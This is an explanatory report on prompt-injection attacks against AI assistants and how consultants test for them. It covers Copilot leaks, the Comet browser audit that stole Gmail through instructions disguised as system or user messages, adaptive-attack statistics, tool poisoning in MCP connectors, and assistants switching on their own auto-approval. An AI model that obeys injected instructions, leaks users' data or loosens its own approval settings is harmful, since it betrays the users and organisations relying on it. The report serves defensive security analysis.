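CaMeL might not have stopped EchoLeak, because its rules apply to tool calls and Copilot leaked the data by displaying an answer. The designers would have had to treat the chat window as a way for data to leave the company and apply the rules there too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include displayed output in their principle, and give embedded links as an example of a dangerous output.

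They suggest the map-reduce or dual-model pattern for CV screening, one of their ten examples. The CV company's system is already close to map-reduce, because the ranking model reads one CV at a time, has no tools and returns a score. An applicant therefore cannot make it lower a rival's score or send an email. But an applicant can still raise their own score by hiding an instruction in their CV, because limiting an agent's actions does little against an attacker who only wants to influence its judgement.

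### Whether prompt injection can be fixed

David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix prompt injection, because nothing inside a language model separates instructions from data. He prefers to call the flaw a "confused deputy", an old term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who it is acting for. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot make that check reliably.

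The official record of EchoLeak, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), makes the comparison David C warns against. This entry in the vulnerability list of Spain's national cybersecurity institute classes EchoLeak as command injection, which is closely related to SQL injection. A security team that relies on the label might look for a way to clean the input. David C also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, because so many websites had come to depend on databases before their developers learned to protect them.

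Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences depend on current language models, but they think careful design can keep a system secure even when its model is vulnerable. David C largely agrees, and recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model, citing both their paper and CaMeL. He adds that companies should log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed.

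The disagreement is over how much risk remains once the design is in place. The optimists' case is strong when an assistant has a narrow task, such as picking from a fixed list of replies. It is weaker for Copilot, whose appeal is that it combines outside emails with internal documents. EchoLeak also shows that a safeguard can fail even if it doesn't use a language model. The link filter and the content security policy were ordinary code that worked as written, but their developers had overlooked a notation in the first and a forwarding service in the second.

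### New leaks and defences in 2026

Several later flaws in Copilot followed the same pattern. In June 2026 the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, an attack that needed one click on a genuine Microsoft link. Copilot's search page treated text in the link as an instruction. The protection against dangerous output took effect only after Copilot had finished its answer, and by then the browser had already requested an image. The request went through a Bing service on Microsoft's list of permitted sites. Like the Teams service in EchoLeak a year earlier, it fetched outside addresses for anyone who asked. In August TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another attack, CoSnitch, which also planted lasting false entries in the assistant's memory.

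On 3 December the team that had found EchoLeak, now called Cato AI Labs, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Each began with an unopened email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file or a piece of code, and in one case a documented block on outgoing traffic failed. Microsoft closed the three paths between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knows of no real attacks, although the headline of Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes ReLeak as a "campaign".

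Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made." The team has developed a commercial defence against such attacks, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Still, three new routes for getting data out of Copilot after Microsoft had already repaired it support the view that closing one route at a time does not remove the underlying threat.

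Other companies' lists of permitted sites have failed too. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent. Cowork could contact only approved addresses, but these included Anthropic's own service, so an attacker could make the agent upload a victim's files to the attacker's account there. In July a researcher got the Claude chatbot to reveal a user's name, city and employer through the sequence of links it followed on a hostile website. Anthropic then stopped its web tool from following links found on pages it had fetched.

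OpenAI took a more general approach in June with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests. Because the setting restricts only what leaves ChatGPT, injected text can still affect the accuracy of an answer, as OpenAI states. Willison welcomes the setting because it doesn't rely on a model's judgement, but he infers that ChatGPT's default settings offer no robust protection against a determined attacker.

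The best result for defences that do rely on a model's judgement came in August, from a test Anthropic commissioned of auto mode. This feature of its coding agent decides which actions to allow without asking the user. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. Asking the user may be a weak alternative. In a separate study, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands.

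If the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and if attempts within a scenario tend to have the same result, the upper limit is closer to 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious software package that a project's instructions present as a normal part of its tests.

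## The audit of the Comet browser: how consultants test an AI product

Comet is a web browser from Perplexity, an AI search company. An assistant in its sidebar can read the page on the screen, search the browsing history, open other pages and click through them much as a person would. Before the launch, Perplexity hired Trail of Bits, the security firm that had reviewed the safetensors format, to attack these features. The consultants did the work in April 2025, and the firm described it ten months later in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

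A consultancy engagement usually runs through seven stages, though firms name and combine them differently.

| Stage | What the consultants do | What Trail of Bits published about Comet |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and access | Agree with the client what to attack, for how long and with what inside knowledge | The AI browsing features; the month |
| Threat model | Map components, data flows and trust boundaries | Two trust zones and the tools that connect them |
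| Hypotheses | Work out which attacks ought to succeed | A hostile page could reach the user's private accounts |
| Tests | Try the attacks | Four techniques, five working exploits |
| Findings and severity | Write up each flaw and rate it | The exploits, without ratings |
| Recommendations | Propose fixes | Five, addressed to AI companies in general |
| Retest | Check whether the fixes work | Nothing |

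### Scope and access

Consultants who can read the source code don't have to guess how a filter works, so they come closer to the worst case in the time they have. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI service in five parts. Four combine white-box attacks with an audit of the code, and the fifth reviews the configuration of the servers. Trail of Bits doesn't state whether it had Comet's code, how many people worked on the audit or how long they took, so readers can't tell how much work the five exploits required.

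### The TRAIL method

Trail of Bits calls its threat-modelling method TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). The firm started with Mozilla's Rapid Risk Assessment, which covers a single component, extended it to whole systems, and added parts of two NIST guides (Trail of Bits, 2025).

The consultants first list the components and the connections between them, using the client's documents and long conversations with its staff. They place a trust boundary wherever a security control guards a connection, or should guard it according to the system's requirements. Components that share boundaries form a trust zone. The CV company could have found the boundary it missed, between its applicant database and its dashboard, by looking for controls that should exist.

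Next, the consultants pair each connection with the people who might abuse it, and call each pair a threat actor path. An analyst using STRIDE lists the kinds of threat that apply to a component, whereas the consultants use TRAIL to identify who could misuse a connection and what they would gain. The CV system has twelve data flows and four outside parties, which give at most 48 pairs, and an analyst could quickly drop many of them.

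The consultants write threat scenarios for the plausible pairs. Each scenario describes how an adversary could exploit one connection that crosses a boundary. A 2023 review of Pacman, which installs software on Arch Linux, included a scenario about a stolen signing key. The thief could publish a malicious version of a package with a different but valid signature, and Pacman would install it without warning the user that the signature had changed.

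A client can stop there, with a "lightweight" threat model of scenarios and summary recommendations. In the comprehensive version, the consultants investigate further and combine scenarios into findings. They rate how severe each finding is and how hard it would be to exploit, then propose a stopgap and a lasting fix. In 2022 they found that a dashboard for Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs in a Kubernetes cluster, had no access controls, so anyone who discovered the dashboard's address could study the cluster before attacking it.

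Trail of Bits argues that one design flaw can cause many separate bugs, and that fixing the design prevents more of them. This is plausible, but the firm supports it with examples from its own engagements and does not compare its approach with other methods.

### From a web page to the user's Gmail

The consultants divided Comet into two trust zones: the user's machine, which held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools moved data between the two, so the consultants hypothesized that a hostile page could use those tools to take data from accounts where the user was logged in, or to act in the user's name. Comet met all three of Willison's conditions for a leak.

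Every exploit aimed to steal the user's Gmail messages. The attacker placed instructions on a web page so that, when the user asked the assistant to summarise it, the assistant would send the messages to the attacker's server. The four techniques disguised these instructions as guidance on summarising, a security check, a system message or a request from the user. Many worked better in combination.

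Three boundaries failed in each case. The assistant treated a stranger's text as instructions, it could open Gmail with the user's login while working on an unrelated page, and it could send what it found there to an outside address. The firm's five recommendations cover all three failures: modelling threats from the start, separating instructions from outside content, testing regularly with realistic attacks, giving agents the fewest permissions they need, and validating and monitoring their inputs. If David C is right that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, limiting permissions is the most dependable of the five. It is also awkward for Perplexity, because much of a browser agent's purpose is to act in the user's accounts.

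The auditors found five ways to reach the same goal, which shows that the assistant was easy to mislead. The firm published no tests of what else an attacker could have done with it, such as buying something or deleting files.

### After the audit

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits the consultants with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits refers readers to Perplexity for the fixes and reports no retest of its own. It also gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether an exploit worked every time or once in fifty attempts.

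On 25 July 2025, three months after the audit, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported another flaw. According to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, a hidden comment on a Reddit page could make Comet's assistant read a one-time password in the user's Gmail and give the attacker what they needed to take over the user's Perplexity account. Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but Brave retested it and found it incomplete. On 13 August the flaw seemed to be fixed. Brave published its account a week later, then tested again and found that the flaw still wasn't fully fixed.

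Brave was developing its own browsing agent and stood to gain from bad publicity for a competitor, but PPC Land reports that several research groups found serious flaws in Comet between August and October 2025. Chaikin and Sahib traced the flaw they found to Comet's practice of passing a page's text to the model without distinguishing it from the user's request. Trail of Bits' second recommendation addresses this practice. Perplexity may have blocked the consultants' five exploits without removing their common cause, or a later change may have reintroduced the weakness. The published accounts don't contain enough information to tell which happened.

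Perplexity later built a detector for hostile web pages. It caught 91% of attacks by the company's own figure, compared with 85% for GPT-5 used as a detector, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*.

### Two firms, one product

The public record is better for WhatsApp's Private Processing, which lets an AI model summarise a user's messages inside sealed server hardware, where even WhatsApp's owner, Meta, is not supposed to be able to read them. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) has chapters on goals, targets, coverage, threat actors, threat scenarios and findings. Its title indicates that the consultants also reviewed the fixes.

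Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 issues from 12 weeks of effort, of which 8 were high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. One of the eight high-severity issues concerned remote attestation, the hardware's proof of which software it is running. Nothing guaranteed that the proof was fresh, so a user's phone could not verify that it described the server's current state. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the eight flaws could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. Meta dealt with all the issues before release, according to CyberInsider (2026).

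Meta hired a second firm, NCC Group, whose audit took 115 person-days, according to a separate CyberInsider article. heise online's *Writing Help* reports that NCC Group found 21 issues and that both firms independently found several of the critical design flaws.

The overlap between two teams gives a rough idea of what both missed. If one team finds n₁ flaws, the other finds n₂, and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

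N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose that seven of the WhatsApp issues appeared in both reports. The estimate would be 21 × 28 / 7 = 84 flaws, of which the two firms together had found 42. This assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that both teams searched the same parts of the system. Some flaws are more obvious than others, so teams tend to find the same ones, and the true total would be higher than the estimate. If the teams had different assignments, the true total could be lower. A client needs two reports to make even this rough estimate.

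Two firms paid by the same client are independent of each other but not of the client, who sets the scope and usually has a say in what becomes public. Audits with bad results are probably less likely to be published. A competitor has an incentive to publish bad results, and in Comet's case a competitor published a failed retest.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

Microsoft's in-house AI red team attacks the company's products to find risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. By October 2024, the red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from these operations.

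They recommend starting with the harm an attack could do and working back to the ways of causing it, much as an attack tree does. The harm depends on where a company uses the model. The same language model poses a much greater risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with fiction. The model's abilities also matter, because testing a small model with instructions in an elaborate encoding wastes time if it can't decode them.

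In one of the five case studies, an AI video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. A malicious video file could exploit a known type of flaw to reach the service's internal resources, without involving the language model. The developers updated the component and isolated it from the network, which is also how the CV company protects its parser. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that attackers rarely need the mathematical methods common in the research literature, because simple, handwritten attacks on the whole system often work as well or better. McHire's forgotten password supports this point. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many operations found ordinary flaws and how many found new ones, so the lesson rests on experience and selected cases.

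The team had too many products to test entirely by hand, so it wrote PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates variations of an attack, runs them and scores the answers. Running an attack many times also shows how often it works. In a test of gender bias, the team sent each prompt to an image generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

People still decided which risks deserved attention and what counted as harm. Language models can judge whether an answer contains hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, where the team relied on experts. The team also worked with psychologists and doctors on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress.

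Microsoft's team doesn't expect to finish securing an AI system. It recommends break-fix cycles, in which testers attack, developers repair and testers attack again, partly because a repair can introduce a new weakness. The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it.

### How many findings are serious, and how many get fixed

The largest set of figures is in the *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. It is based on more than 16,500 penetration tests carried out over five years at nearly 3,000 organisations. Cobalt, a company that sells such tests, supplied the data. The report covers software of all kinds and gives separate figures for AI applications.

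| | AI and language model tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|
| Share of findings rated high risk | 32% | 12% |
| Share of high-risk findings fixed | 38% | 86% at the typical organisation |

Of 100 findings in AI tests, 32 are high risk and about 20 of those remain open. Of 100 findings in tests generally, 12 are high risk and a typical organisation leaves about two of those open. The comparison is loose, because the 86% resolution rate describes a typical organisation and the 38% rate describes a type of test, but only a large error could account for a tenfold gap. The 38% is up from 21% a year earlier.

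In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's technology chief, Gunter Ollman, attributes the low rate mainly to flaws inside language models, which a customer's security staff often cannot fix. That fits what David C and others have found about prompt injection. Ollman recommends continuous testing, which Cobalt sells. The rate may also be low because many AI findings are recent and their owners have had less time to deal with them.

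The 32% also depends on what testers choose to record. In the WhatsApp audit, 8 of 28 issues were high severity, or 29%, which is close to Cobalt's figure. Leaving out the 12 informational notes would have raised the share to 50%. Companies that pay for an AI test may also not be typical of those that use AI.

BreachLock, another company that sells security tests, found at least one weakness from the OWASP list for language models in every AI application it tested, and prompt injection in 28% of them, according to Security Magazine's *AI Applications Contain Security Vulnerabilities, According to Report* (2026). The first number is not very informative, because the list is broad and includes minor problems. The second is surprisingly low for a flaw that nobody knows how to remove. Either many of the applications never read text from strangers, or the testers failed to find the flaw in some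 that do.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose that consultants attack the CV-screening system with 300 doctored CVs and all of them fail. If each had the same probability p of success, and the attempts were independent, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The consultants can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 1%. That sounds reassuring until many people try. If 100 applicants each submit a CV with an attack that works 1% of the time, the probability that at least one succeeds is

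1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

For a bound of 0.1%, the consultants would need about 3,000 failed attempts, and no number of failures gets it to zero.

As with the 720 attempts on Anthropic's auto mode, the bound is looser if the attempts resemble one another. If the 300 attempts are rewordings of 30 ideas, the bound could be nearly 10%. If they are all versions of one idea, the consultants have learned little except that this idea fails.

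Successful attacks can be spread unevenly across scenarios. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts in a public competition succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of 13 models. If the attempts had been divided evenly among the 37 scenarios, with the same 0.5% success rate in each, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 13 did. Some of the difference arose because participants chose where to focus their effort, but the rest is probably because a few scenarios were much weaker than average. For a company whose product resembles one of those, the 0.5% figure would understate the risk.

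### Attackers who adapt

A tester's attempts also have to resemble those of future attackers, who adapt each attempt to how the system responded to the last one. Each failure makes a later success more likely, so the attempts are not independent, and a success rate measured on a fixed list of attacks doesn't apply to them.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured how much this changes. They took 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get past a model's own restrictions), most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, they chose the attack method they thought most promising. Their automated methods all propose attacks, score them and use the best to produce the next batch. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The attack success rate rose from as little as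 1% on a standard set of attacks to over 95% for two defences that mark or repeat the trusted text, and from 2% to 96% for one that trains the model to resist. The most resistant of four detectors still let through 71% of attacks.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of the scenarios, one automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The researchers conclude that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust, only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that it should be given weight in proportion to how hard the evaluators tried to break the defence.

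The test conditions favour the attacker, who has ample computing power and sometimes sees the detector's confidence score. A real attacker emailing a stranger's assistant gets no such feedback, but can often buy the same product and practise attacks on their own account, so the advantage is more realistic than it looks.

Three papers from 2026 support the main result on a smaller scale. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that did well on fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones, on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability. *AutoDojo* (2026) shows that fixed tests can make a defence look better than it is. The standard attack works on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model appears excellent. *RAISED* (2026) reports that an automated attacker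 made no progress against its defence, but does not count this as a success because the attacker had received no signal to learn from.

### What the public competitions found

Competitions come closest to testing a system against many adaptive attackers at once. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model failed at least once on every type of misbehaviour tested. Attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those typed directly into the chat.

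The organisers (the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute) then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks. A single attempt produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts raised this to nearly 100% for most models. Because these attacks had already worked on some model, the rates overstate what an average attacker achieves, but they are a fair guide to what happens once someone publishes a good attack.

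The next such contest, held in late 2025, was harder because participants had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes continued at a roughly steady rate to the end, so the participants weren't running out of ideas. One person's family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. A consultancy's report would therefore have been very different depending on whether it employed that person.

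Attackers in this contest could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The contest now recurs, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds up to August 2026, as well as a bug bounty on agents as companies run them.

By autumn 2026, people found it hard to break the best models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail less than 1% of the time against attacks carried over from the competition. They then replaced the human attackers with 16 AI agents that shared notes and copied one another's best attempts, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of 100 scenarios in which each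 model withstood the first 150 attempts.

| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |

The bottom row is the clearest available example of how a test with no successful attacks can mislead. The weaker attacker failed against Gemini 4 Argon 15,000 times in a row. If those attempts are treated as independent, the upper bound on its success rate is 0.02%, and at that rate 150 attempts per scenario would break about 3 scenarios in 100. Against the same model, the stronger attacker broke 13 in 100, and 34 in 100 with its full budget.

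Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to finished products. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, and a model might resist harmful ones better. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the protections that surround Gemini. In a smaller test with those protections on, a version of their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 attempts.

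The results also qualify two earlier findings. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that people outperformed automated search, and Microsoft's team stressed human creativity. A year later, a strong AI attacker is finding weaknesses in models that human competitors can barely break. A consultancy that tests only by hand, or uses last year's model as its attacker, may now give a false sense of safety. Human judgement is still needed to choose the goals and check the results. Nasr and colleagues verified every success by hand because automated judges can be fooled in the same ways as the systems they judge.

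### Repeating a test and testing again

Language models' answers vary, which also complicates retests. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, many failed. Even small changes to an attack can change the result. One of the Comet exploits contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the consultants corrected them, the assistant recognised the message as a fraud. Had they tested only the corrected version, they would have recorded the attack as a failure.

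Testers therefore need to repeat their retests. If an attack worked half the time before a fix, it has a 50% chance of failing in a single retest even if the fix did nothing. Five failures in a row would happen by chance only 0.5⁵ ≈ 3% of the time. A useful finding includes the number of times the testers ran the attack, the number of times it worked, the model's version and settings, and the protections that were switched on. Settings are easy to forget, but 30% of replayed attacks worked against the model Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode on, compared with 35% with it off.

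If the old attack fails five times after a fix, that shows only that this attack has stopped working. Testers should also look for new ways to exploit the same weakness, as Brave did when it found that Comet's first fix was incomplete.

ETSI advises testing again after a major model update. The same advice applies to the threat model, which records only the risks present at the time of the assessment, as Trail of Bits warns clients in *Continuous TRAIL* (2025). Between Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, resistance to the weaker attacker rose from 17% to 79%, so a report on the first would not have applied to the second. After the next update, resistance fell from 79% to 76%, but with 100 scenarios that difference could easily be chance.

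Trail of Bits advises companies to keep a library of attacks and run it regularly. The CV company would replay its 300 doctored CVs, several times each, whenever it retrains the ranking model or its supplier releases a new base model. This is cheap and would reveal if an old flaw had returned. But the library is a fixed list of the kind that Nasr and colleagues found misleading, so when the base model changes, the company should also pay for an attacker, human or AI, who bases new attacks on the model's responses.

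## Approving an AI coding assistant for company use

Perplexity could give its consultants whatever they needed to test Comet, but a company that buys an AI tool usually gets only a contract, some certificates and a settings page.

Suppose an accounting software company with 200 developers asks a consultant whether to approve an AI coding assistant. The company, the assistant and all figures about them are invented, but the assistant has features common to real products such as GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q Developer and Cursor. It reads a project, writes code, runs commands and connects to outside services. The consultant cannot see the assistant's source code or the vendor's servers, so the assessment has to rest on documents, the history of similar products and a trial.

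### Finding the tools already in use

The consultant looks for assistants already in use by checking expense claims for subscriptions, the inventory of company laptops for editor extensions, and network logs for traffic to AI services. An anonymous survey can find some of the use that these records miss, provided that the company promises not to punish anyone. The consultant finds that 60 of the 200 developers already use an assistant through a personal account, and that together they have installed 40 different connectors to other services.

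A personal account can have worse terms than a business account for the same product. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* warns staff that since 24 April 2026 GitHub has used data from personal Copilot plans to train its models unless the user opts out. Business and Enterprise plans are exempt. The university allows personal plans for university code only if the user has turned training off and obtained written approval.

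### What the assistant reads and where the data goes

The assistant reads the file on the screen, but it may also search the whole project, read the output of earlier commands, or fetch a web page or bug report. The consultant asks whether each of these sources can contain secrets and whether a stranger can write to it. For example, configuration files often contain passwords, and anyone can file a bug report on a public project.

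Cursor sends code to its own servers for all its AI features and advises customers in highly sensitive environments to be careful. The code still goes through Cursor's servers when customers pay a model developer directly and use their own access keys, according to guidance that Defra, the UK's environment department, has since replaced.

Data retention can vary within one product. Microsoft reports that on Copilot's business plans, GitHub keeps no prompts from chat and code completion in the editor, but keeps prompts from other uses for 28 days and usage data for two years. The meaning of a setting can also change. Cursor once promised never to store code from users in its Privacy Mode, but Defra found that this mode allowed encrypted storage for some features and that the original promise applied only to a separate Legacy Mode. The consultant therefore keeps a dated copy of the terms and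 asks the vendor to put the retention periods in the contract.

Stolen session data can give an attacker access to other systems. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, reports that an attacker obtained a key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier that trained and ran models for it. The key gave access to stored recordings of agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A few recordings contained credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of Cursor's internal tools, archived source code and support emails. Cursor cut off the supplier's access and replaced its own credentials.

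Sessions in Privacy Mode were not in the store. Outside that mode, Cursor puts the share of users with exposed sessions below 0.05%. If all 200 developers had worked outside it, and each had faced that risk independently, the chance that at least one was affected would have been at most

1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

The attacker also found credentials that customers had sent to Cursor's support staff. A privacy setting for coding sessions doesn't cover support messages, so the consultant adds them to the data map.

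### Connectors and automatic approval

Most connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 as a common way to link models to tools. A connector, which the protocol calls a server, supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The assistant's software adds this list to the model's input, then adds the result of each tool call the model makes.

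The descriptions and the results can therefore both carry injected instructions. Hiding instructions in a description is called tool poisoning. Padilla explains in *Exposed by Design* (2026) that a local connector runs as a program on the developer's machine, with the developer's access to files, while a remote one runs on a server elsewhere. A remote connector receives whatever the assistant sends it.

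By default, the constructed assistant asks for approval before it runs a command or uses a connector. If 200 developers each approve 50 actions a day at five seconds each, they spend about 14 hours a day in total on approvals. Many developers will want automatic approval, which lets the assistant act without asking. The model is then the only check on an injected instruction. People are a weak check, since few of the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused a clearly dangerous command, but they can at least notice something odd.

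Some products offer a compromise, a list of commands that run without approval. Even commands that look harmless need care. In *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), AWS acknowledged prompt injection problems involving common commands for searching and displaying text, which its assistants could run without confirmation.

The consultant allows automatic approval only inside a container, an isolated environment on the developer's machine. The container holds no credentials and can reach only a short list of network addresses.

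### How secure connectors are

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, studied the protocol's public registry, which listed 21,643 connectors in August 2026. A scanner read the source code of 14,353 of them and flagged a serious weakness in 11.1%. Kraishan checked 294 findings by hand and judged only 56% to be real. Correcting each category for its false alarms lowered the share to about 7.6%, mostly connectors open to the network without proper access control. At that rate, about three of the 40 connectors the company's developers had installed would have a serious weakness.

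Instead of reading code, Padilla tested 414 of the 640 live connectors found on the public internet in July 2026 and reported 68 flaws. The paper gives more prominence to its finding that 91.8% of the tested connectors lacked OAuth, a standard way of granting access. That figure is harder to interpret because a connector may use a different kind of login or offer only public information.

Estimates of how many connectors contain tool poisoning range from zero to 5.5%. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 connectors that found it in 5.5%. Kraishan's scanner found none in 14,353. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, found 833 vulnerable connectors among 67,057, but suspicious descriptions in only 18, or about 0.03%. At a rate of 5.5%, Kraishan's sample would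 have contained almost 800 cases. The scanner could miss disguised instructions, but probably not that many, so the 5.5% more likely comes from a looser definition or more false alarms.

The bigger problem for a company that approves connectors one by one is that they can change after approval. Kraishan compared versions of 8,900 connectors and found that 40.6% had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. For most of these, only the wording of a description had changed. But 370 connectors, or 4.2%, had moved to a different host under the same name, and the protocol doesn't notify anyone who has already installed them. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine. The registry keeps no record of changes to the tools themselves, so the true amount of change is unknown.

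Popularity is little help in choosing connectors. The scanner flagged a serious weakness in 7.5% of the most popular tenth before correction for false alarms, not far below the overall rate. The consultant approves five connectors, has the company run its own copies at fixed versions, and treats every new version as a new request.

### Settings and past flaws

An assistant that can edit its own settings can remove the limits placed on it. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes such a flaw from August 2025, in which an injected instruction could make Copilot switch on automatic approval and then take over the developer's machine. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, rates its severity at 7.8 out of 10 and links to Microsoft's patch. The consultant therefore checks that an administrator controls the important settings and that the assistant cannot change them. Copilot's business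 plan already lets administrators impose privacy settings that users cannot override, according to *GitHub Copilot for Business*, a guide by the consultancy Equal Experts.

Two Cursor flaws disclosed in the same month involved connectors. SecurityWeek reports that Cursor didn't ask for approval before creating the file that lists connectors, so injected text could add a malicious one and run code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* describes the second flaw: after a developer had approved a harmless connector, an attacker who could edit the shared project could change it without triggering a new approval request. Cursor fixed the second flaw in version 1.3, and NSFOCUS's *Cursor Remote Code Execution Vulnerability (CVE-2025-54135)* lists 1.3.9 and later as safe from the first. Tenable found no sign that anyone had exploited either flaw before disclosure.

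Several of the most important advisories of 2026 also concern a gap between what a person trusted and what the software did. In February, Microsoft patched five Copilot flaws with severities from 6.5 to 8.8, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday* (2026). One of them let connectors start in a project that the developer had not marked as trusted, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Microsoft GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2026). In June, AWS warned in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that once a user trusted a project, Amazon Q could automatically run commands from its configuration files. AWS released an update but offered no workaround.

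In July, the security company Wiz published a flaw that undermined the approval prompt. Mascellino (2026), in *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, reports that several assistants asked permission to change a harmless-looking file and then changed a sensitive one elsewhere on the machine. Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw, while Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the report but not released a fix by 9 July. Anthropic disputed that this was a vulnerability in Claude Code, its coding agent, arguing that users who trust a folder and approve an edit are responsible for that decision. That argument is weak when the prompt names the wrong file. Wiz's *GhostApproval* adds that in some cases the model's reasoning had identified the dangerous target, but the prompt left it out. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence of real attacks.

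In August, the researcher Elad Meged showed similar failures in the default configurations of Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* reports that Meged found three flaws in one Claude Code component, each new one after Anthropic had patched the last.

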